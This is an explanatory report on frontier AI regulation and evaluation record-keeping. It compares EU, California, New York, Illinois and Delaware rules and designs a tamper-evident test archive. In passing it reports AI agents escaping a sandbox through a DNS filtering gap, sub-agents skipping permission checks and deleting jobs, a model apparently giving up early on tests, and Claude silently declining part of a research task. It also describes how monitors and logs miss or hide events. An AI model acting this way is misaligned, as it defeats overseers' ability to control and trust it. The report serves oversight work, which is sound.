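The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has such risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires labs to draw up technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, and keep it up to date. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of any adversarial testing and of the evaluation strategy, including its criteria, metrics and methods. Article 55 requires labs with such models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

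The European Commission's AI Office can ask for this documentation, and Article 91 lets the Commission demand any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model and request access to source code. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules, refusing a request or supplying misleading information. Under the Act's timetable, the power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did.

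The Act is less clear about how long companies must keep records. Article 54 requires a company based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. These articles set no period for a company established in the EU. This could matter for OpenAI, which names an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU.

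### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, fills most of that gap for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary and gives a company one way to show that it complies with the Act. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Safety and Security chapter requires companies to give the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must justify accepting the remaining risk, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how testers ran and scored the tests. A council with a good evidence file and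 decision record would already have most of this.

For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, along with any runs that materially affect how a reader would understand the risk. The AI Office can later ask for more samples.

Five samples can easily miss a problem. If an official had received five of Model K's 60 runs, the chance that none of them came from the 11 suspicious ones would be:

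49/60 × 48/59 × 47/58 × 46/57 × 45/56 ≈ 0.35

The company should have added the suspicious runs anyway, but only if someone had noticed that they mattered. The AI Office's right to ask for more samples is therefore probably more useful than the first five samples.

A signatory must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations, their results and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also keep track of its key decisions about systemic risk, though it can store this information in different places and compile it only when the AI Office asks. The chapter sets no retention period for complete transcripts, but a company that deletes them cannot answer a later request for samples, so it would be prudent to keep them for the same period.

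The chapter requires a company to divide responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. A company can give oversight to a board committee, ownership to suitable executives, monitoring to another senior executive and assurance to someone such as the head of internal audit. The executive who monitors the risk must not also run activities that could create it, such as research or product development. OpenAI's July 2026 restructuring put its safety teams under a vice president who also runs research and would therefore be a poor fit for the monitoring role. OpenAI may have given that role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer.

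The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It must keep its documentation of an incident for at least five years.

### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

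A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. One is how the company reviews test results and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another is the internal governance that ensures people follow the process. The act doesn't require a safety council, a board committee or a decision record, so the company chooses its own arrangements and describes them in the framework.

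With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The act does not expressly give any official the right to inspect the underlying tests, though the attorney general could seek them in an investigation or lawsuit.

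The company may redact its published documents, for example to protect trade secrets or security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the act's only retention period, and it doesn't cover test transcripts that were never part of a published document.

A company must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, since stolen model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the act defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion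 in damage.

The Hugging Face breach would probably meet the definition only under the category for models that deceive their developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber skills, not their willingness to deceive, so lawyers could argue over whether that exception applies. The breach fits more easily under the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

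Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Large developers face a penalty if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited misleading statement, fail to report an incident or fail to comply with their own framework. The act does not list failure to keep records as a ground for penalties, but a company that promises in its framework to keep certain records violates the act if it breaks that promise. A council that wants legal backing for its records can therefore ask the company to promise in the published framework to keep them.

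Good records would also help a company defend itself. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. To defend a claim about a model's safety, the company would need to show what it knew when it made the claim.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees who work on the risk of critical incidents report dangers anonymously. Developers must update whoever made a report every month. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If a covered employee used this channel to send a warning like the emails OpenAI's employees sent before the Hugging Face breach, the developer would have to share it with the board.

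### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to requiring raw test evidence. An early State Senate print of its RAISE bill would have made large developers record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. It also proposed annual outside audits and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

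Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not require companies to keep replicable test records. It also no longer requires them to keep an unredacted copy of the safety protocol with the date of every revision, a duty that Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* described in the bill the legislature passed in 2025. As in California, companies must keep for five years only the information they redact from published documents.

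A duty to make tests replicable would have been demanding, because a company would have had to preserve the task, the supporting software, the settings, the scoring method and perhaps access to the model version it tested. Some of this is sensitive, since the details of a cyberattack test could help an attacker. But a company can keep a record without publishing it, so the need for secrecy alone is a weak reason to have no duty.

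The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, otherwise follows SB 53 closely but is stricter about reporting incidents. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office every two years, naming their major owners and people the office can contact.

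The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the list of violations includes failing to follow the company's own framework but leaves out failing to keep records. The new office can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It might use this power to ask for more information about tests. Requiring companies to store every transcript for years would be a bolder use, because the power mainly concerns reporting.

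### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required annual third-party audits from 2030, to give the young AI audit industry time to grow, but the enacted version doesn't require them. Illinois became the first state to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

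The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the enacted version, requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

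The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, public reports and audits, including the duty to follow its own framework. If a company wrote in its framework that its council reviews every release, the auditor would want evidence that the reviews took place. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior staff with enough authority to carry them out. The act does not require the company to keep decision records for this purpose, but an auditor would find it hard to confirm compliance without them.

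The company must let the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal of materials. These limits protect secrets, but the company could end up holding the only copy of the evidence behind an audit, with no express duty to preserve it.

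The company must keep the unredacted audit report for "as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Here "a frontier model" could mean a particular model or any frontier model the company offers. If it means any model, a company that always has one deployed could never delete a report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general.

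Illinois also has the five-year rule for redacted information and the 72-hour deadline for incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing to 7 July and states that only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalties match New York's. Some duties begin in 2027, a year before the audits.

All three state laws could face a federal challenge. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The firm thinks California's and New York's laws could be prime targets. A company that keeps records only because one state requires them may therefore have to reconsider its policy after a court ruling. California's SB 53 also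 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal government contract.

### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 shows how a company turns these duties into documents and jobs. It is both OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

The main record of a decision is the documented justification for accepting a model's risks. OpenAI's wording closely follows the Code's. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and external experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate". This qualification seems to allow a justification without any advice from the council. A stricter framework would at least require the lab to attach the council's finding.

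The rules for changing the framework are more precise. OpenAI allows these people and bodies to propose an update:

- the Safety Advisory Group
- the head of safety systems
- the head of Preparedness
- the chief information security officer
- the chief compliance officer
- the general counsel
- executive leadership

OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs to remain state-of-the-art and adequate. OpenAI then presents material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight". It publishes those changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

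Lawyers are a sensible choice to manage a document written for legal compliance, because they follow changes in the law, but whether the framework is adequate is partly a technical question. The framework gives the Safety and Security Committee no express vote on an update. OpenAI also doesn't commit to recording proposals that its legal department turns down, so a future investigator could miss an important one. Who can propose changes depends on who holds these posts, and it is uncertain who heads Preparedness after the August dispute over whether that team still exists.

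OpenAI assesses the framework at least once every 12 months. It commits to drafting and carrying out a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code, but makes no similar commitment for SB 53. For EU purposes, the board of the Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk, although most of the relevant staff probably work for the American parent. The board will need its own access to the evidence to oversee that risk effectively.

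The six-month check on Model Reports also has exceptions. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the Code's terms. Release plans can fall through, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra, and the framework doesn't specify whether the older model's report would then need updating.

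OpenAI's framework contains no retention schedule (a table showing which records a company keeps, for how long, and who is responsible for them). It also does not commit the company to preserving evaluation transcripts. OpenAI may have internal rules on both, but SB 53 makes only the published framework enforceable.

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. Besides the weaker language on outside testing, internal models and the council's role, the group points out that OpenAI left out its commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a Critical threshold. The new framework says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but this commitment does not cover development.

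OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law, while the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. OpenAI also wants to use different definitions of catastrophic risk in the Preparedness Framework and to apply it without the laws' computing thresholds. This explanation is reasonable because a company may want to try out a strict safety rule without risking a fine each time it revises the rule.

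But when a law enforces a company's own promises, each promise the company adds to its official framework gives it another way to break the law. Cautious lawyers will therefore recommend promising as little as the law allows, even at a company that intends to do more.

OpenAI may still have some legal exposure under the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. If OpenAI publicly claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework when it knew it did not, the attorney general could argue that the claim was misleading. The Frontier Governance Framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on deployment decisions, which might make some of that text part of the enforceable document. Both arguments appear untested. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics claim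 OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated California's AI safety law, but cites no ruling.

### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Company law gives directors a separate reason to want records. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and then to monitor it. The modern doctrine comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Shareholders who sue under it have a hard time winning, because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

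*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. A shareholder obtained board records and used them to argue that the directors had never set up a system to oversee food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings about contamination in earlier years, but the minutes showed no sign that the board had heard about them.

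Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had to follow food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court didn't accept either as a substitute for oversight by the board. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and revived the lawsuit, which a lower court had dismissed.

The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue a claim against the directors. Boeing had handed over hundreds of thousands of pages before the suit, and the judge could draw conclusions from what was missing from them. According to the complaint, no board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety, the board didn't regularly discuss it, and management chose when to raise it. The case settled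 for $237.5 million, paid by the directors' insurers.

In both rulings, the judges decided only that the case could go on. They had to accept the shareholders' factual claims at that stage, and they did not find that the directors had broken their duty. But the missing records helped defeat the directors' attempts to end the cases early. A board that discussed safety every month but wrote nothing down might have looked just as negligent as one that never discussed it.

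No Delaware court appears to have applied these rulings to a frontier AI company, but a lab that trains models capable of serious cyberattacks would have trouble arguing that model safety is a minor operational matter. SB 53 strengthens the comparison, because oversight claims have usually involved legal compliance, and a large developer now has a legal duty to follow its own framework. A board with an active safety committee, regular reports and clear minutes would be much better able to defend itself, even if one of its decisions turned out badly.

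Minutes can also count against directors. If they show that directors heard about repeated escapes and did nothing, they would support a claim that the directors consciously ignored warnings. Some lawyers may therefore prefer very short minutes, but *Marchand* and the Boeing case show the danger of recording too little. A 2025 change to Delaware law also makes formal records more important, because it generally limits shareholders' inspections to core documents such as minutes and board materials. Directors can therefore rely less on informal messages to show that they were paying attention. Useful minutes would list the reports the directors received, the questions they asked, what they decided and when they would check the result.

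These cases set no retention period and barely cover raw test data. But under US federal court rules, a company that reasonably expects litigation must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it deletes them to deprive the other side of evidence, the court can tell a jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the company. The duty can cover all relevant test data, transcripts and messages, but routine deletion may remove the earliest evidence before the duty begins.

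### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and creates no enforceable duty. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that he described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

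A company that follows the accord would probably produce more records, because an auditor and a board committee both need documents. But nobody can sue a company for ignoring the accord. A lab should base its retention rules on the laws and treat the accord as a reason to expect questions from the White House and the press.

### The rules compared

The Illinois entries on records and retention come from the engrossed text. In the three state rows, "large developers" are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

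| Instrument | Who it covers | Policies, summaries and reports | Raw test evidence | Retention | Who may demand or receive records | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for systemic risk | Technical documentation, evaluation results, incident records | No express duty to keep transcripts; Commission may request further information | Ten years for the EU representative of a company based elsewhere | AI Office, Commission, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
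| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Companies that sign it | Model Report, allocation of responsibility, key decisions, incident records | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation; more on request | Ten years for evaluation and mitigation documentation; five for incidents | AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California SB 53 | Mainly large developers | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | None | Five years for redacted information | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
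| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Mainly large developers | Similar to California, plus a disclosure statement | None; no duty to keep replicable test records | Five years for redacted information | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large developers | Similar to California, plus an annual audit report from 2028 | Auditor may see necessary material; no express duty to keep it | Five years for redacted information; deployment plus five years for the audit report | Auditor, state emergency agency, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
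| Delaware duty of oversight | Directors of Delaware corporations | No required list; minutes and board reports are the usual evidence | None | No set period | Shareholders with a proper purpose, courts | Damages, with no fixed limit |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Voluntary internal controls, external auditor and board committee | No legal duty | No legal duty | Nobody has an enforceable right | None |

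## Building the evidence archive

The laws leave most raw test evidence to the company's discretion, so the council has to decide what the lab keeps. A practical test is whether a competent person new to the work, such as a new council member, an auditor or a regulator, could use the archive two years later to see what the testers did, repeat it, and learn why the council decided as it did. Many of the original staff will have left by then, so the files have to make sense without them.

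Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three security incidents. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered. They also asked about the task prompts and the models' reasoning traces, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. With a well-labelled archive, a lab could answer the questions about scope quickly. Affirming that there were no other incidents is much harder, because it depends on whether the archive contains every run.

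### The records to keep

The table lists what someone unfamiliar with the test of Model K would need to repeat or judge it. A spreadsheet of the model's 60 failed attempts would not be enough.

| Record | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Every prompt, output, tool call and result, with times | Without them, nobody could find the 11 runs in which Model K gave up early |
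| Prompts | The exact text, including standing instructions and task files | Small changes in wording can change a score |
| Scaffold | Version and settings of the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step | A poor tool can make a strong model look weak |
| Grader | Its code or model version, its instructions and each verdict | A stricter grader can turn a success into a failure |
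| Environment | An image (a complete saved copy) of the test machines, plus the network settings | Reviewers need to check whether the model could have reached the internet |
| Checkpoint | The weights of the tested model and their hash, a short code that identifies the file | The company may have released a different version |
| Failed and discarded runs | The whole run and the reason for excluding it | Leaving out one success would invalidate the 4.9% bound |
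| Monitor alerts | Each alert, who closed it and why, and what share of traffic the monitor checked | An absence of alerts may only mean that the monitor was off |
| Decision record | The finding, conditions, vote and version of the safety framework | Test results alone do not explain why the company went ahead |
| Dissent | The member's own words and any answer | A later reader can see which risks the council knew about |

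Network settings are easy to leave out of the archive because engineers change them often. The OpenAI agent that escaped in September 2026 used a gap in domain name filtering. OpenAI then closed the gap, so an investigator with only the current settings could not reproduce the escape.

Testers should give each run a number before it starts. If the numbers go from 1 to 63 and the file contains 60 runs, a reader will know to ask about the other three.

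### Standard formats and repeat tests

A test score can be almost meaningless without details of how the test was run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the software that presents the questions and scores the answers.

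Their project defines a common format for evaluation results. A record identifies who ran the test, the model and how the testers accessed it, the settings, and how to interpret the score. It distinguishes tests by the developer from tests by an independent party. If a setting is unknown, the record lists it as missing instead of giving a default value. An optional companion file contains individual prompts and outputs, and for agents it can include tool calls and logs from the test environment. Nobody can edit an accepted record, so contributors correct mistakes in a separate notice.

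A lab could adopt this format without rewriting its tests, because the project supplies converters for three common evaluation frameworks, including Inspect AI. The project accepts partial records because it collects results from many public sources, so a safety council should make the optional parts required and add monitor alerts and its own decisions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes further items, such as changes testers made while a test was running and the criteria for running it again.

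Even with complete records, a repeat test won't give identical results. Models usually generate text partly at random, and Batzner and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different results on different serving software. An outsider repeating the test therefore has to compare success rates.

Suppose the stranger repeats Model K's 60 attempts and gets three successes. If nothing about the test has changed, those three successes could have fallen anywhere among the 120 attempts. The chance that all three would fall in the second series is:

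60/120 × 59/119 × 58/118 ≈ 0.12

This could easily be due to chance. With six successes, the same calculation gives about 1.4%, which would be a good reason to look for a difference between the two set-ups or a fault in the original record. The council should decide in advance how large a difference would reopen a case.

### Hashing and chain of custody

The stranger also needs to know that nobody has altered the files. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code called a hash. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same one. If Model K's decision record includes the hash of checkpoint 7, anyone with access to the weights can later confirm they have the right model.

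A hash stored beside a file gives little protection, because someone who changes the file can replace the hash too. Linking the records makes this harder. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row of a log has a sequence number, the hash of the previous row and its own hash. In simplified form:

hash of row n = SHA-256(hash of row n − 1, n, contents of row n)

If someone edits the row for run 37, the row's contents no longer match its hash. If they recalculate the hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in row 38. Deleting the row leaves a gap in the run numbers. A program that recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the first break in each case.

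But an administrator with full control of the log could rebuild every row from 37 onward, and the new chain would pass the check. The administrator could also delete the last three rows, leaving a shorter but unbroken chain. To catch either change, somebody else must already have a copy of the latest hash. The lab can deposit that hash every hour in a place the administrator doesn't control. Then only records added since the last deposit could be changed without detection.

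The lab should also use append-only storage, which accepts new records but refuses edits and deletions before a set date. This protects against accidents and most insiders, but a company that controls the storage may still find a way around it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out more generally that an append-only log run by the operator can provide evidence of tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator.

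Separate custody reduces that problem. An outside auditor or timestamping service can hold the hashes without seeing secrets, because nobody can recover a transcript from its hash. The same service can timestamp the hash of a test plan before testing begins. If someone later accuses the lab of lowering its passing score after seeing the results, the lab can produce the plan and show that the score was set before testing.

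These methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording AI agents, traces them through earlier work on timestamping and on logs that people can check efficiently. One design arranges the hashes in a tree, so a lab can prove that a single record belongs to the archive without handing over the rest. For 481 million records, the proof needs about 29 hashes, or less than a kilobyte of data, because 2^29 is roughly 537 million.

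Chain of custody also includes access. A hash can show that a file has changed but not that someone has copied it, so the archive should log every time a person or program opens, copies or exports a record. Each entry should include the name, time and reason, and the archive's own administrators should not be able to edit the log.

### Events that never reached the archive

None of this can show that the archive is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log that outsiders can check without trusting the operator, states that completeness is not one of its goals. The recorder protects the events it receives but cannot detect whether others are missing.

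*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, because the harness had linked the false or incomplete entries correctly. A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains why it is easier to disprove a claim about an agent than to support one. Suppose a lab claims that an agent never exceeded its permissions. One authenticated action outside a complete list of those permissions disproves the claim. To support it, the lab must show that no action is missing from the record, which requires at least a recording point that the agent cannot bypass.

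Recording the same activity in several places and comparing the counts can reveal gaps in a test archive. The inference engines record how many requests they answered, the network gateway records which connections it allowed, and OpenAI's Control Room gives each research job a number. If 1,000 jobs ran and the archive contains transcripts for 990, somebody has to find the ten missing transcripts.

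Anthropic has published two examples of missing records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes one of them. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of linked computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which skipped permission checks and also ran without monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and only the deletion alerted staff. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

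The other case involves contractors who rated and tested Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that, for eleven months, an internal setting turned off the filters that block help with biological weapons. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic could search the conversations afterwards only because it had kept the transcripts. A lab should keep a safeguard's log running even when the safeguard is off, and the archive should alert someone when expected records stop arriving.

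Monitors can leave gaps even when they work as designed. According to the blogger's commentary, the monitor sampled 0.2% of the type of traffic in which the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating occurred. If the monitor sampled each request independently, it would have about a 2% chance (1 − 0.998^10) of sampling at least one request from a ten-request incident. The archive should therefore record the sampling rate alongside the alerts.

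### Evidence that AI systems produce or could alter

AI models now help write the tests, grade the results and summarize the transcripts, so some of the evidence about a model may come from that model or a closely related one. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says that models that can automate AI research might do much of the work behind a risk assessment. In that case, it recommends that developers use very high standards of evidence and examine whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

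A model can distort the evidence without planning to deceive anyone. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), another commentary, describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved the known methods but would not invent new ones, and staff discovered the refusals three days later when they read its notebook. Anyone who saw only the results could have concluded there were no new methods to find.

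Reasoning traces need similar care if training has rewarded the model for what it wrote in them. Anthropic meant to exclude reasoning from its reward calculations. It estimates that some was included in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to thezvi. A lab that discovers such a fault should attach a note to the checkpoint's record, because it affects how much anyone can rely on older transcripts.

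Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August Risk Report, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. The Next Web reported that the model took 24 minutes and found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and published them. Such criticism is useful because people can check it against the documents. A favorable review would be harder to interpret, since the model was assessing its own developer and model family.

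For each AI-generated item, the lab should keep the model's version, its instructions, the files it could access, its full output and the name of the person who checked it. When the lab summarizes transcripts, it must keep the originals available. People should also check a random sample of an AI grader's verdicts. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the grader's error rate is about 1%.

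An agent should never be able to edit the archive, and the agent's records should pass through a recorder outside its environment. People should also review the recorder's code. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, so a lab could easily end up with AI-written logging software that nobody has read closely.

Cryptographic signatures can help establish where an output came from. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a specific set of model weights. While developing it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, the text fragments its models read and write. The signing has caught one rare, harmless fault. Signatures make it harder to swap the model or change a transcript, but a signed statement can still be false.

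### Anthropic's logging goal

Anthropic publicly aims to move toward an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development by 1 January 2027. The company wants comprehensive, centralized records of all critical AI development activities. It plans to use AI to search these records for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, including AI systems. In October 2024, Anthropic described a narrower plan to centralize its main security logs.

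The goal was still open on 24 November 2026, with 38 days left. None of the 12 entries in the roadmap's update list reports progress on it, though the work on signing token traffic is relevant. Anthropic has kept the same target date since at least May. Most of the entries announce finished goals or changes to goals, so the lack of news doesn't mean the project is late.

Anthropic has been less specific about how long it will keep data. *Previous goals* (2026) says staff finished an internal report on data retention on 29 March 2026. In May the company decided not to set a new goal with a deadline, reasoning that its other internal processes would keep the work moving. But it started a major project to change retention for certain future models, and the August Risk Report describes a move toward keeping customer data for 30 days on the most capable models. That period is meant for detecting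 misuse across many requests and would be far too short for an archive of safety decisions.

The logging goal is nonbinding, and its public description does not define "critical" or give a retention period. When Anthropic published the Risk Report, its after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use on its most sensitive clusters. It would help if the company reported what share of its internal agent activity reaches the central records.

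### What storage costs

The table estimates the size of a large archive in decimal units, without compression. It assumes a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month. A lab should substitute its own figures.

| Material | Assumptions | Size | One copy for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 481 million, averaging 200 kilobytes | 96 terabytes | $23,000 |
| Longer transcripts | 481 million, averaging 2 megabytes | 962 terabytes | $231,000 |
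| One checkpoint, weights only | 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | $480 |
| Fifty reviewed checkpoints | Same | 100 terabytes | $24,000 |
| Every save from a long training run | 1,000 saves, 14 bytes per parameter | 14,000 terabytes | $3.4 million |

Storing 481 million transcripts of 200,000 bytes each would take 96.2 terabytes. Keeping three copies in different places would cost about $69,000 a year, probably less than one engineer's salary. The price of storage is therefore not a good reason for a frontier lab to delete its evaluation transcripts.

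Training saves are much larger than the weights alone because they also contain the data needed to resume training. An outsider who wants to repeat a test needs only the weights, so the lab can keep the checkpoints that the council reviewed and delete most of the others.

Searching the archive may cost more than storing it. At about four bytes per token, a 200-kilobyte transcript is 50,000 tokens, so an AI model reading all 481 million transcripts once would process about 24 trillion tokens. Even at ten cents per million tokens, that would cost $2.4 million. Good labels reduce this cost by letting staff first narrow the search by model, date and test.

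### How long to keep each record

The best reason to keep evidence for a long time is that people often discover problems late. Anthropic's contractor gap lasted eleven months, so a lab that deleted conversations after 90 days would have lost most of the evidence. Old tests can also become more useful when researchers learn what to look for.

Privacy law limits what the archive can keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, so the chance that a record might be useful later is a weak justification for keeping it. Most tests can avoid this problem by using invented people, but the archive may still take in real people's data when an agent escapes and collects it, or when the lab tests its monitors on customer conversations.

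*aiAuthZ* offers a partial solution called crypto-erasure. The archive encrypts the contents of each row, and the hash chain covers a digest of the contents. After the retention period, the system erases the encrypted contents but keeps the row and adds a note of the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that a decision took place. However, somebody could recover a short entry, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matched the digest. Adding a long random value before hashing, and erasing it with the contents, prevents this.

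Hazardous content is harder to archive. Transcripts of attacks like Astra's on hardened software are the best evidence of what a model can do, but anyone who steals them could use them to carry out similar attacks. The lab should store them in a separate encrypted vault and require two people to approve access.

Competitors may also want the archive, since they could use it to train a model that imitates the original. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack of this kind if they also improve the copy's results on certain high-risk tests. At 200 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts total two gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Limits on bulk export would protect against such copying better than a long list of approved readers, since most legitimate reviews need far fewer files.

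The proposed schedule below balances these concerns. A lab would have to lengthen any period that is shorter than its legal duties require.

| Record | Keep for | Custodian | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
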